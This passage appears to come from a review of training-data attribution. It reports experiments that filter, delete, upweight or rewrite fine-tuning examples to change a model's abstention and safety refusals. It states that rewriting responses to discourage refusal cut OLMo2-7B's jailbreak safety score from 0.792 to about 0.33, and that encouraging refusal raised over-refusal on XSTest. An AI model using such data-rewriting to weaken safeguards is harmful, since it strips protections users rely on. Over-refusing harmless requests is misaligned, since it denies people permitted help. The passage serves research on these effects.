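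The shortcut can work well on real data. Vector Filter gave the best overall results when Qwen2-7B was fine-tuned on OpenAssistant conversations, which include a few per cent of toxic text. Training on only the 5% of data it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on the full dataset (67) and an "evil" rating of 0.8 out of 100, compared with 2.3 for the full dataset. This result doesn't conflict with the failure on mathematics, because openly toxic text is easy to recognise.

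### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

If a high score means that an example strengthens a behaviour, deleting it should weaken the behaviour and giving it more weight should strengthen it. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no known answer. They used EK-FAC to score the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They then took the top 2.5% and bottom 2.5% of examples by score and either deleted them, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses. They made the same changes to random examples and kept the data order fixed.

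Deletion and upweighting had weak, unstable effects, often no better than random changes and sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't help. Rewriting the responses as abstentions consistently increased abstention, and rewriting them as attempts to answer reduced it. Both effects were much larger than those of rewriting random examples.

They found a similar pattern for safety refusals in OLMo2-7B. The table gives the model's score on a set of harmful jailbreak prompts. Higher scores are safer, and the unchanged model scored 0.792.

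| Change | Highest-scoring examples | Lowest-scoring examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Rewriting examples to encourage refusal also made the model refuse harmless requests more often. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples this way lowered its result on XSTest, which checks for this, from 0.516 to 0.252. On the jailbreak prompts, rewriting random examples to discourage refusal reduced safety nearly as much as rewriting the highest-scoring ones, though the choice of examples mattered more on most other safety benchmarks.

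Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores identify examples with "leverage" that reweighting fails to use. This is useful for changing a model, but it doesn't show that the original examples caused the behaviour, because a rewritten response is new training data. Rewriting worked for both the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked examples. Many prompts in both groups involved unanswerable questions, so the scores may mainly have found prompts on the right topic. When the new responses discouraged abstention, choosing examples by their projection onto an internal direction for unanswerability worked about as well as using influence scores. The projection method did much worse when the new responses encouraged abstention, perhaps because many of the examples it selected already contained abstentions.

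Deletion is the more direct test of causation, and influence functions failed it in Luo and colleagues' study. Dai and colleagues, however, got clear effects from removing almost the same share of their data. Their models learned grammar from scratch, so the corpus was the only possible source. Luo and colleagues' fine-tuned models may have learned to abstain during pretraining, or from the many fine-tuning examples that remained. If so, deleting any 2.5% of the fine-tuning data would have little effect, however well a method had ranked the examples.
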